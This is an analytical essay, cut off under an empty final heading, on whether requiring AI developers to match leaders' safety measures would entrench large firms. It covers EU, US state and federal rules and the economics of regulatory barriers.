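# The regulatory-moat objection to leading-practice safeguard requirements for AI

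## What the requirement is and what the objection says

Under a leading-practice requirement, every covered AI developer must match the strongest safeguards that any leading developer has adopted. The regulatory-moat objection is that the largest developers can meet such a requirement fairly easily while smaller rivals struggle to, so a rule meant to prevent disasters ends up shielding the biggest companies from competition.

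### Frontier developers and their safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce output such as text, code or images. Frontier AI is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The leaders are the few developers with the most capable models and the largest revenue. A challenger is a smaller or newer developer whose models compete with the leaders' or could soon do so. Rules on frontier AI seldom apply to every developer, and the covered developers are those large or capable enough to fall under a given rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as the standard way to decide which developers are covered, and cites a vetoed California bill that set its threshold at $100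 million in training costs.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that an AI model causes or enables serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense. Safeguards vary widely. A misuse filter, for example, is software that reads what the user types and what the model writes back, and blocks the exchange if the user is seeking something dangerous, such as instructions for growing a lethal virus. Developers usually also train the model to refuse such requests, because any single layer of protection has gaps. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes this layering.

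Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without any filter. A developer might keep the weights on isolated machines and require two employees to approve any transfer. This safeguard makes no sense for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A rule that required it would put an end to open-weight releases, not just make them more expensive.

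Developers also test models before release. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people perform a task with the model's help and with only the internet. If the task is a step towards a biological weapon and the model helps a great deal, the developer has reason to hold back the release or add stronger filters.

### Why a regulator might copy the leader

In principle, a regulator could decide how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable and require safeguards that bring the risk below that level, but nobody yet knows how to do this well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this predicament the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may write useless rules if they act before the evidence is in, or allow serious harm if they wait. A regulator can work around the problem by requiring companies to match the leader's safeguards. It can know that a company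 has built a filter, runs it, and still has customers without knowing exactly how much risk the filter removes.

Congress once took this route with toxic air pollution. It first told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits based on health effects, but that went badly because it was uncertain which pollutants were dangerous, according to a court decision published by FindLaw. Congress then switched to limits that match what the cleanest plants already achieve.

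Competition is another reason for the requirement. A developer that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and an article in Lawfare argues that rivalry among the labs is already causing a race to the bottom on safety. If every developer must meet the same high benchmark, none gains by skimping. Uneven safeguards also let attackers choose the less protected models. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reported that the safeguards of two leading models held up under its tests, while those of two others were broken cheaply. It proposed a common minimum made up only of defences that some developers already use.

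The leader's practice shows that a safeguard is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence that the safeguard is sufficient. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that a think tank ranked Anthropic first but still judged that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with the gravest threats.

### Leading practice and widely accepted practice

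Suppose five competent developers, A to E, all run a basic filter that blocks openly dangerous requests. Developer A, the leader, also runs a second AI model that reads whole conversations and stops those in which a series of innocent-looking questions is leading towards a weapon. Widely accepted practice means what most competent developers already do, which here is the basic filter, so a rule requiring it would not make B to E change anything. A rule requiring leading practice would make each of them build or buy something as good as A's second model, although all four had decided, for good or bad reasons, to do without one.

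The two benchmarks also change at different speeds. If B and C voluntarily copy A, three of the five developers run the second model and it becomes widely accepted practice, perhaps after some years. Leading practice changes on the day A switches the system on. It might never change back, because a rule that refers to what a leader *has adopted* would, read literally, still bind B to E after A had found the second model useless and turned it off. As a real example of leaders moving first, Bengio, Molchanovskyi and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards to their new models. A leading-practice requirement would have obliged every other developer to do the same.

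Safety law mostly relies on something closer to widely accepted practice than to leading practice. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors in *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) to judge firms by "good practice", meaning the standards it recognises as satisfying the law. It reserves the term "best practice" for measures that usually go beyond the legal minimum. But where a single event could harm large numbers of people, a firm may have to look for measures beyond good practice and adopt those that are reasonably practicable, a test that weighs the reduction in risk against the sacrifice needed to achieve it.

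The European phrase "state of the art" mostly means accepted good practice rather than leading practice, despite how it sounds. The European Commission's definition, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), covers what practitioners accept as good practice and need not include research still at an experimental stage. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises that definition as so vague that it is nearly circular. Judging by how the term is used for medical devices, the paper places it closer to current good practice in industry than to the highest feasible level of precaution. American negligence law also relies on industry practice, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), though a 1932 case about tugboats lets courts require more when an industry's common practice is unreasonable. California's AI law, which is already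 in force, requires large developers to say how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and the word "consensus" brings the standard closer to what most firms do.

A true leading-practice rule is unusual, but the air-pollution law contains one. A new plant must at least match the emission control that the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12 percent, as the D.C. Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, explained. These minimums apply regardless of cost, as the same court had said in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). The lack of a cost exception and the stricter standard for new plants both matter for AI.

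### The objection in five premises

A regulatory moat is an advantage that a firm has because its rivals find a rule harder to meet than it does. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* attacks a regulatory framework that Anthropic has proposed and describes how such a moat could form in AI. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, outside evaluators, lawyers and government relations. Once the law makes these a condition of releasing a model, every other firm has to pay for them to enter the market, while Anthropic had taken on the expense anyway.

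People who make the objection often leave steps out. Written in full, it has five premises:

1. The rule makes every covered developer match the costliest safeguard that any leader has adopted.
2. Matching it costs a lot, and most of that cost does not shrink with the size of the firm.
3. Some challengers therefore leave the market, stay out of it or stay small, and the market concentrates.
4. Leaders influence the benchmark and can raise it to their advantage.
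5. The harm is great enough that lawmakers should weaken the requirement or drop it.

A leading-practice requirement refers to the *strongest* safeguard, but the first premise is about the *costliest*. These are often the same, but a cheap filter can outperform an expensive one, and a developer that matches the strongest protection at lower cost has met the requirement. Who has to spend money also depends on how the regulator sets the benchmark. If one leader has the best filter and another has the best weight security, a regulator who takes the best of each creates a standard that no existing company meets, so the leaders have to spend money as well.

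The second premise is about cost. Building a security programme costs roughly the same whether a firm has a million customers or a hundred million, but the computing needed to screen conversations grows with their number. The premise holds only if most of the total cost is fixed, like that of the security programme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes this line of reasoning, summarises it as the belief that each dollar spent on assessments and paperwork is a dollar not spent on model development, and that this loss can put startups that depend on venture funding out of business.

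A cost does not by itself concentrate a market, because firms can absorb it, raise more capital or buy the safeguard from someone else. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* has a good answer to the usual reply that thresholds exempt startups. A startup can experiment freely below the threshold, but the rule begins to apply at about the moment the startup becomes a credible threat to the leaders. A threshold based on spending can even cover a lab that has no revenue yet. However, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that the cost of training alone rules out an industry with many firms, so frontier AI would have few competitors under any rules. The third premise therefore needs some reason to think that the requirement, and not the price of chips, keeps other firms out, since a small number of challengers doesn't establish this.

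The fourth premise gives the objection much of its political force. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has observed that large AI companies often write regulation, and the institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* discusses his remark. The objection does not strictly need this premise, because if matching today's benchmark drives challengers out, the market concentrates whether or not any leader influences the benchmark. The premise adds that the problem could get worse over time, since a leader that sees the effect has a motive to repeat it.

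The last premise is a value judgment that combines two claims. The first is that the loss of competition outweighs whatever the requirement does to prevent catastrophe. The second is that the government should respond by weakening the requirement, though it could instead keep the requirement and help challengers pay to comply. *Certified Safe* rejects the objection's conclusion while conceding that approval rules could burden small firms and new entrants. It calls this burden a "shallow challenge" that subsidies and extra help from the regulator could solve.

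### Three claims that resemble the objection

The moat objection is different from the view that all AI regulation is bad, though the two are easily confused. Suppose every safety rule delayed useful products equally for every developer. A person might reasonably oppose all such rules, including a leading-practice requirement. But if the delay cost each firm the same share of its business and drove none out, there would be no moat, and the objection would be false even though the rule was bad. A person can also accept all five premises and still want developers to report accidents, pay for the damage they cause, and keep up with widely accepted practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is written in roughly this spirit. It favours regulation with obligations proportionate to the risk, so that organisations have the resources to comply.

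Another claim, that the labs exaggerate the risks of their own products, has no bearing on whether the moat exists. *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* (Harrison, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's suggestion in February 2025 that officials should ask whom a safety rule benefits when a "massive incumbent" requests it. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises a similar suspicion because the warnings from big US labs coincide with the arrival of cheaper Chinese models. Even if the warnings were overblown, the objection would fail if the strongest safeguards were cheap to copy, because no challenger would leave the market. If the warnings were accurate and sincere, a challenger that could not afford the safeguards would still have to leave, and the lab that gave the warnings would have fewer rivals. The size of the risk does matter to the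 fifth premise, because the worse the catastrophe, the more competition it would be worth giving up to prevent it.

The third claim, that the industry has captured its regulators, is closest to the objection. Regulatory capture is a regulated industry's success in turning rules or regulators to its own advantage, but that advantage need not be a moat. Leaders could use their influence to get a benchmark so low that every developer already meets it, which would be capture but would keep nobody out. A regulator that no company has lobbied could also shut out challengers by copying the leaders' safeguards in good faith. *Certified Safe* describes a similar mechanism in product approval, where firms that submit many products tend to get quicker decisions and need to provide less evidence, which favours large, established producers even without capture. A leading-practice requirement goes further,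 because the leaders can influence the benchmark without persuading anyone. A leader that wants a stricter rule for its rivals need only adopt a safeguard that is both stronger and more expensive, and an honest regulator then has to impose it on the rest.

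## How close current laws and bills come to requiring the leaders' safeguards

As written, most of the main US and EU rules on frontier AI hold a developer to common industry practice or to its own published promises, and none automatically requires the leaders' safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a leading-practice requirement, though mainly for how developers test their models and much less for the filters they install. The objection's first premise could still prove true in practice, depending on how auditors, regulators and courts apply the wording.

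### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. The Act is vague about how to do this, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice with the details in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign, since other developers have to prove compliance another way. Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI voiced support. The Act's own duties, which began to apply in August 2025, bind developers whether or not they sign.

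The glossary in the Code's safety and security chapter distinguishes two benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. "Best practice" is whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of such models as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". In European usage, the phrase usually means something closer to accepted good practice. The Code's definition can be stricter than a leading-practice requirement, because a technique may be at the forefront of research before any company has adopted it.

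How much this matters depends on where the Code uses the phrase. It requires state-of-the-art methods for testing models, estimating risk and checking whether safeguards withstand attack. The safeguards themselves need only be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something newer, as long as they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Each developer defines and justifies that level itself. But in a recital, an introductory statement that guides interpretation, the signatories accept that doing enough will frequently mean using "at least the state of the art", except where something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk.

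In the earlier example of five developers, only A runs a second model that reads whole conversations. Under the Code, B would have to test its own basic filter against the best available attacks. If a string of innocent-looking questions got through and left the risk above B's own limit, B could not release the model as it stood. B could then copy A's system, open the model only to vetted customers, or train it to refuse more. A therefore does not automatically raise the standard for B's filter by adopting a better one, but it can raise the standard for B's testing by inventing a better attack, which B would then have to test against.

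For weight security, the Code mostly lists measures such as encrypted storage, background checks and limits on who can access the weights. A developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and none are needed for a model less capable than one already free to download. The list does not grow when a leading developer protects its weights more heavily.

The Code calls for "simplified ways of compliance" for small and medium-sized companies where proportionate, without lowering the safety standard they must meet. They may report in less detail and ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but they must still do state-of-the-art testing.

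One exemption may even favour established developers. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model" that the developer knows well enough to compare. The Code assumes that a developer knows its own earlier models this well, but assumes the same of another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A leader releasing a minor new model can therefore often compare it with an earlier one, whereas a newcomer has no earlier model and would need unusually good access to another company's.

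### How much of the Code was already industry practice

The objection is most worrying if the benchmark works as a ratchet, so that one leader adopts a measure, the rule spreads it to everyone, and nobody can ever drop it. One way to look for a ratchet is to check whether the Code copied what leading companies were already doing. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. The documents included safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage severe risks, and model cards, which describe individual models. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

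This counts somewhat against the first premise. If five companies had already published something on a measure, the drafters were probably not imposing one leader's own practice on the rest. But the evidence is weak. A passage can be relevant and still describe something much weaker than the draft required, as when a company merely mentions that it tests for biological risks. The passages are also the companies' own statements, and Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge compliance. They looked at leading companies, so the overlap is weak evidence of how much more a challenger would have to do. Nor can a comparison with a single draft establish a ratchet, which is a change over time. To find one, a researcher would have to date each leader's adoption of a measure and see whether later versions of the Code included it.

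CSET seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about the final text, judging that it went "far beyond current industry practices". It cited assessments in which almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept, and fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to threats such as bioterrorism. The two findings are compatible, since many companies may have been doing something under most of the Code's headings while few did it as thoroughly as the Code requires.

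Neither finding fits the ratchet well. If the Code goes beyond what any company was doing, the leaders also have to spend money to meet it, and the drafters cannot have copied the benchmark from one of them. The cost of complying might still create a moat, but not because the Code copied the leaders.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows clause by clause that the two laws are nearly identical on this point. The wording refers to common practice, but this provision only requires developers to describe their approach, and neither law explicitly requires any particular test.

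The enforceable requirement is that a developer must comply with its own framework, so each developer is in effect held to what it has promised. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

This kind of benchmark can disadvantage the leaders. Suppose A promises in its framework that a second model will read every conversation, while B promises only a basic filter. If A switches to a basic filter without first amending its framework, it breaks the law, even though B is lawfully doing the same thing. A's stronger promise increases its own legal exposure but doesn't change B's duties, so A cannot use it to burden B.

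One phrase in SB 53 does encourage developers to make disclosures that are "consistent or superior to industry best practices", according to Gluck's summary. But this is optional, it covers what companies publish and not which safeguards they use, and New York left it out.

Illinois went further with S.B. 315, which requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the Illinois bill as recently approved when its analysis closed in June 2026. CSIS still groups the bill with the California and New York measures as light-touch regulation, built around a safety framework that the developer writes.

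In Illinois, the main issue for the moat objection is what the evaluators measure. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, the benchmark is the same as in California and New York. They have more room to bring in a leading company's methods if they judge whether the framework is good enough.

Proposals to require leading practice have so far fared poorly. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". The best known of the demanding bills, California's SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

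### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the eleven AI bills that did clear committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

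The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two different benchmarks. The first is widely accepted practice, since large developers would have to publish a safety framework covering how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The second is the developer's own framework. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had "substantially complied" with it, so here too much would depend on what the developer had promised.

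The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier, a government-licensed private organisation, to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The definition sets a level of risk without reference to other companies' safeguards.

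Under a test that weighs a model's expected loss against its anticipated benefits, matching the leader's safeguards is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If its anticipated benefits are worth $5 billion, it passes without a leader's filter, even if that filter would cheaply halve the risk. If its benefits are worth only $400 million, it fails even with the filter, because the expected loss would still be $500 million.

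A critic could fairly object that the definition favors popular models. They have more benefits to weigh against their risks, so they could pass with safeguards that would be inadequate for a less useful rival. Under this bill, that advantage would do little harm to challengers, because the verifiers would assess only companies with revenue and spending in the billions.

### The White House accord

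President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, though its backers call it "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It covers internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as instructions to the companies to police themselves.

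The companies and the president's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reports that the companies also promised a year-end roadmap of technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

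The standards due by 31 January 2027 are *minimum* standards for internal controls that the companies are setting for themselves, so the benchmark is another set of promises by developers. A minimum that all six companies can accept is also likely to fall below what the most careful of them already does, which makes it close to the opposite of a leading-practice requirement.

The January standards could still matter to challengers if Congress later wrote them into law. Challengers would then have to meet minimum requirements that six very rich companies had found comfortable and no challenger had helped write.

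### How a soft benchmark could harden

Auditors, regulators and courts can treat a leading developer's safeguard as proof of what is feasible and hold other developers to it, even under a rule that doesn't mention leaders.

The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are a good example because the bill spells out their incentives. A verifier needs a plan to keep its methods current with frontier development, and the government must revoke its licence if those methods become obsolete. It also loses the licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. If a verifier has seen A's second model at work and then moves on to B, which has only the basic filter, approving B's filter puts the licence at risk, while recommending a system like A's has very little downside for the verifier. The bill also protects verifiers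 from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the licence is the main thing they have to lose.

B would have fourteen days to respond with a plan, and the verifier would then give B a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The verification rules do not fine B for declining a recommendation, but B must publish a summary of the assessment, and few companies would want to publish a finding that their safeguards fall short. This pressure could gradually turn a test based on risk into a test of whether B has the same safeguards as A. But only the very largest developers need a verifier, so safeguards would mostly spread from one leader to another.

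Regulators could do something similar under the same bill, which directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. For the verifiers' assessments, officials need only take account of "relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", here without the qualifier "widely-accepted". If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict it by reference to "specified safeguards or security measures". An official specifying a safeguard in a hurry would probably pick one that some developer was already using.

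Something like this may have happened already. According to Fortune (2026), the US government used export controls in June 2026 to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned. It then worked closely with OpenAI. Officials could have used what they had just seen Anthropic do as a benchmark for OpenAI, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did, because the administration has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

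In Europe, the AI Office can ask a signatory to justify its choice of practice, and a leader's published method would be an obvious comparison. The Code's drafters also urged the office to keep issuing guidance between formal updates, which would allow the expected standard to rise without any change to the text. The Code does offer some protection against needless expense. Under one recital, if a developer shows that a more efficient method is at least as safe, that method counts as an advance in the state of the art that merits "consideration for wider adoption". Cheap safeguards invented by challengers could therefore spread this way too.

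Courts would become involved after harm had occurred. In the 1932 tugboat case, an American appeals court faulted tugs for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most of the industry did not supply them. The victim of an AI-assisted attack could similarly argue that B should have had A's filter. New York's law gives private parties no right to sue under it, as Gluck notes, so such a claim would rest on ordinary negligence.

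A's filter would show that the technology existed and roughly what it cost, but the court would still ask whether the expense was reasonable given the danger. This test is less strict than the air-pollution minimums, which ignore cost. But B cannot know in advance how a court will rule, so a cautious lawyer might tell it to copy the leader anyway.

The objection's best argument may be the simpler one that the rules cover few companies. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under the chapter, and the American thresholds also pick out large developers. In such a small group, "consensus" can form quickly. If two of the five developers in the example copy A, a majority runs the second model. Most of the companies whose practice counts may also be leaders, in which case the practice "accepted amongst providers" is largely the leaders' practice. A challenger that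 grows large enough to join the group would then face a standard set by much bigger companies, even though the text required only common practice.

### Which rules the objection hits

The objection is strongest against the EU Code's testing duties, because a leader can raise the standard for everyone else by doing better research, and the standard itself is no lower for small companies. It is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a challenger can comply with a modest framework that it actually follows, at least until a consensus among a few large firms makes modest frameworks hard to defend. Such a consensus could have the same effect under the FRONTIER Act's framework duty. That act's verifiers are the most likely to spread a leader's safeguards, but they would not assess challengers at all. Whether the objection applies to the Illinois law depends on what its evaluators measure,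 and the White House accord does not bind companies that haven't signed it.

Current law therefore does not make challengers copy the leaders' filters or weight security, but a critic can accurately say that Europe expects challengers to test their models about as well as anyone in the world can. Whether this creates a moat depends on how much the testing costs a challenger compared with a leader.

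## How one safety requirement for all can favour large developers

The same safeguard can cost a small developer a far larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one, because part of the cost does not depend on how much the developer sells. The objection's second premise is based on this difference. The further claims that challengers would leave the market, or that leaders would deliberately push the requirement up, also depend on economic theory, most of which comes from older industries such as trucking, refrigerators and petrol.

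### The burden on a large and a small developer

A security programme is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much a firm sells. The computing needed to run a filter is a variable cost, which grows with use. Testing before release is also a fixed cost, although a developer that releases four models a year pays for it four times.

Let F be the fixed cost of a safeguard per year, R the developer's annual revenue, and v the variable cost as a share of revenue. The safeguard costs F + vR in total. Dividing by R gives the burden per dollar of revenue:

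burden = F/R + v

Only the first term depends on the developer's size. Suppose a requirement involves a fixed programme that costs $100 million a year and a filter whose computing costs equal 1% of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Fixed part (F/R) | Variable part (v) | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (a leader) | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| $5 billion | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| $2 billion | 5% | 1% | 6% |
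| $500 million (a challenger) | 20% | 1% | 21% |

A challenger that had been making a 15% profit would now lose money on the same sales, while the leader's profit would barely change. The whole difference comes from the fixed programme. The disadvantage shrinks quickly as a firm grows, and most of it is gone by $5 billion.

The variable part can also differ between developers. The cost of screening a conversation doesn't depend on what the customer pays for it. If both developers spend one cent per conversation, and the leader earns $1 per conversation while the challenger earns 50 cents, then v is 1% for the leader and 2% for the challenger. A challenger that competes on price therefore has a second disadvantage.

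### Changing the assumptions

Suppose first that a specialist company sells the entire fixed programme as a service for 2% of the customer's revenue. The challenger now pays $10 million instead of $100 million, and its total burden falls from 21% to 3%. But if running the service costs the vendor $100 million a year, it needs ten customers of that size to break even, and there may not be ten. Some safeguards are also hard to buy. A vendor can supply a filter more easily than it can control who in the developer's offices has access to the weights. And if the only vendor is one of the leaders, it can charge its rivals as much as they are able to pay.

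Now suppose the challenger has investors but no revenue. F/R is then undefined, so we have to ask instead whether investors will still fund the company. If it expects to earn nothing for five years, the fixed programme adds $500 million to what it must raise. Ignoring interest, investors who give it a one-in-ten chance of success need success to be worth $5 billion more to them. They might accept this for a company that could be worth hundreds of billions, but probably not for one that hopes to serve a small market.

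The $100 million programme also adds proportionally less if training already costs billions. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models in 2024 at over $100 million and projected $1 billion by 2027. For a challenger that spends $3 billion a year on training and chips, the programme raises costs by about 3%, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. But if the rule covers a challenger that competes by training cheaply and spends only $50 million a year, the same programme triples its costs. A uniform requirement could therefore be hardest on the entrants that would do the most to make frontier AI cheaper.

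These variations make the 20% figure a poor guide on its own. The second premise is plausible when nobody sells the safeguard and its fixed cost is large compared with everything else a challenger must spend.

### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of why firms might welcome a costly rule. He argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry could ask the government for cash instead, but new firms would then enter to claim a share. A barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek one. The US airline regulator, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

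Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each loses too little to bother learning about the policy, while the firms that gain will spend heavily to get it. He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be tighter where railways made mostly short hauls, on which lorries competed with them, and looser where farmers owned many lorries. States with better roads also allowed heavier lorries, so the limits partly served a public purpose.

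Readers usually call this idea regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The idea gives a reason to expect leading AI developers to favour requirements that keep challengers out. It also gives a reason to expect exemptions for small developers, because small firms have more political influence than their market share would suggest. For example, when the US government rationed oil imports, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%.

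Stigler's claim is too sweeping for safety rules, because industries have fought many of them. The economist Sam Peltzman later defended a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can more easily afford to prove a new medicine safe than small innovators can. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, similarly concludes that regulation can improve competition or entrench incumbents, depending on its design. The moat objection depends only on this milder version, since a rule can shut out challengers even if nobody designed it to.

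Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist in the 1970s. He expected companies to oppose expensive rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons and gave them a respectable public case. Bootleggers also supported them, because they could sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers were shut.

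In AI, people who fear a catastrophe could be the Baptists, and a leading developer with expensive safeguards could be the bootlegger. One company could be both if it sincerely fears the risk and also expects to profit from the rule. But the bootlegger's support is not evidence that the law is bad, because the Baptists may be right about alcohol.

Yandle also explained why officials go along with such rules. A simple rule that applies to everyone leaves regulators fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce and looks fair. A leading-practice requirement has all of these attractions, and one of Yandle's historical examples is close to such a requirement. London's weavers obtained a clause in the Magna Carta that made all cloth woven in the kingdom match London's dimensions, which they were presumably already using.

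### When a leader gains from a rule that costs it money

Unlike either theory, *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives an exact condition for a firm to profit from a rule it must also obey. The paper models a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms sell as much as is profitable at the going price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining demand, called its residual demand.

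Suppose a rule makes it more expensive for the small firms to serve each customer. They cut back, so the leader can charge more while selling the same amount. The rule also raises the leader's own costs, but the leader still gains if the price it can charge at its original output rises by more than its average cost at that output. It may gain even more by changing how much it sells.

The price rise depends on four things. Let c be the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more customer. Let s be the leader's market share, e the percentage by which small firms expand when the price rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. For small changes, Salop and Scheffman's condition then implies:

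price rise = c × (1 − s)e / [(1 − s)e + d]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule adds $9 a month to the small firms' cost of serving each subscriber. If the leader has 60% of the market, e is 2 and d is 1, the fraction is 0.8/1.8 and the price rises by about $4. The leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If the leader had 90% of the market, the price would rise by only about $1.50, because there would be few small rivals left to hold back. The price would also rise by only about $1.50 if the leader had 60% of the market but d were 4. Customers might be that sensitive to price if they could easily switch to an open-weight model from a developer that the rule does not cover.

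Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals close. A firm that raises rivals' costs doesn't need to lose money first or drive anyone out. They gave the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

The formula is harder to apply to AI because it uses the rivals' *marginal* cost. A fixed security programme does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a surviving challenger no direct reason to raise its price. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrates on variable costs. The expense that creates the biggest gap in F/R + v therefore favours large developers mainly by reducing the number of rivals. As Salop and Scheffman also mention, if average costs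 rise enough, some small firms leave and others never enter.

That route may not pay off for the leader. If the leader in the $100 million programme example keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $250 million in new revenue to recover the cost, which is half the revenue of one departing challenger. If three equal leaders each pay for the programme and divide that challenger's customers evenly, each gains about $67 million in profit, less than the programme's cost. The rule would then pay off for them only if they could also raise prices, or if it removed a challenger that would have grown much larger. But a leader that already runs the programme pays nothing extra when the law requires it, so almost any loss of competition leaves it better off.

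The leader can gain without everyone else losing. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that prices can fall and smaller firms' profits can rise. Their calculation also counts only effects on buyers and sellers, so it leaves out other people, such as the victims of an AI-enabled attack.

### When the leader's own conduct sets the benchmark

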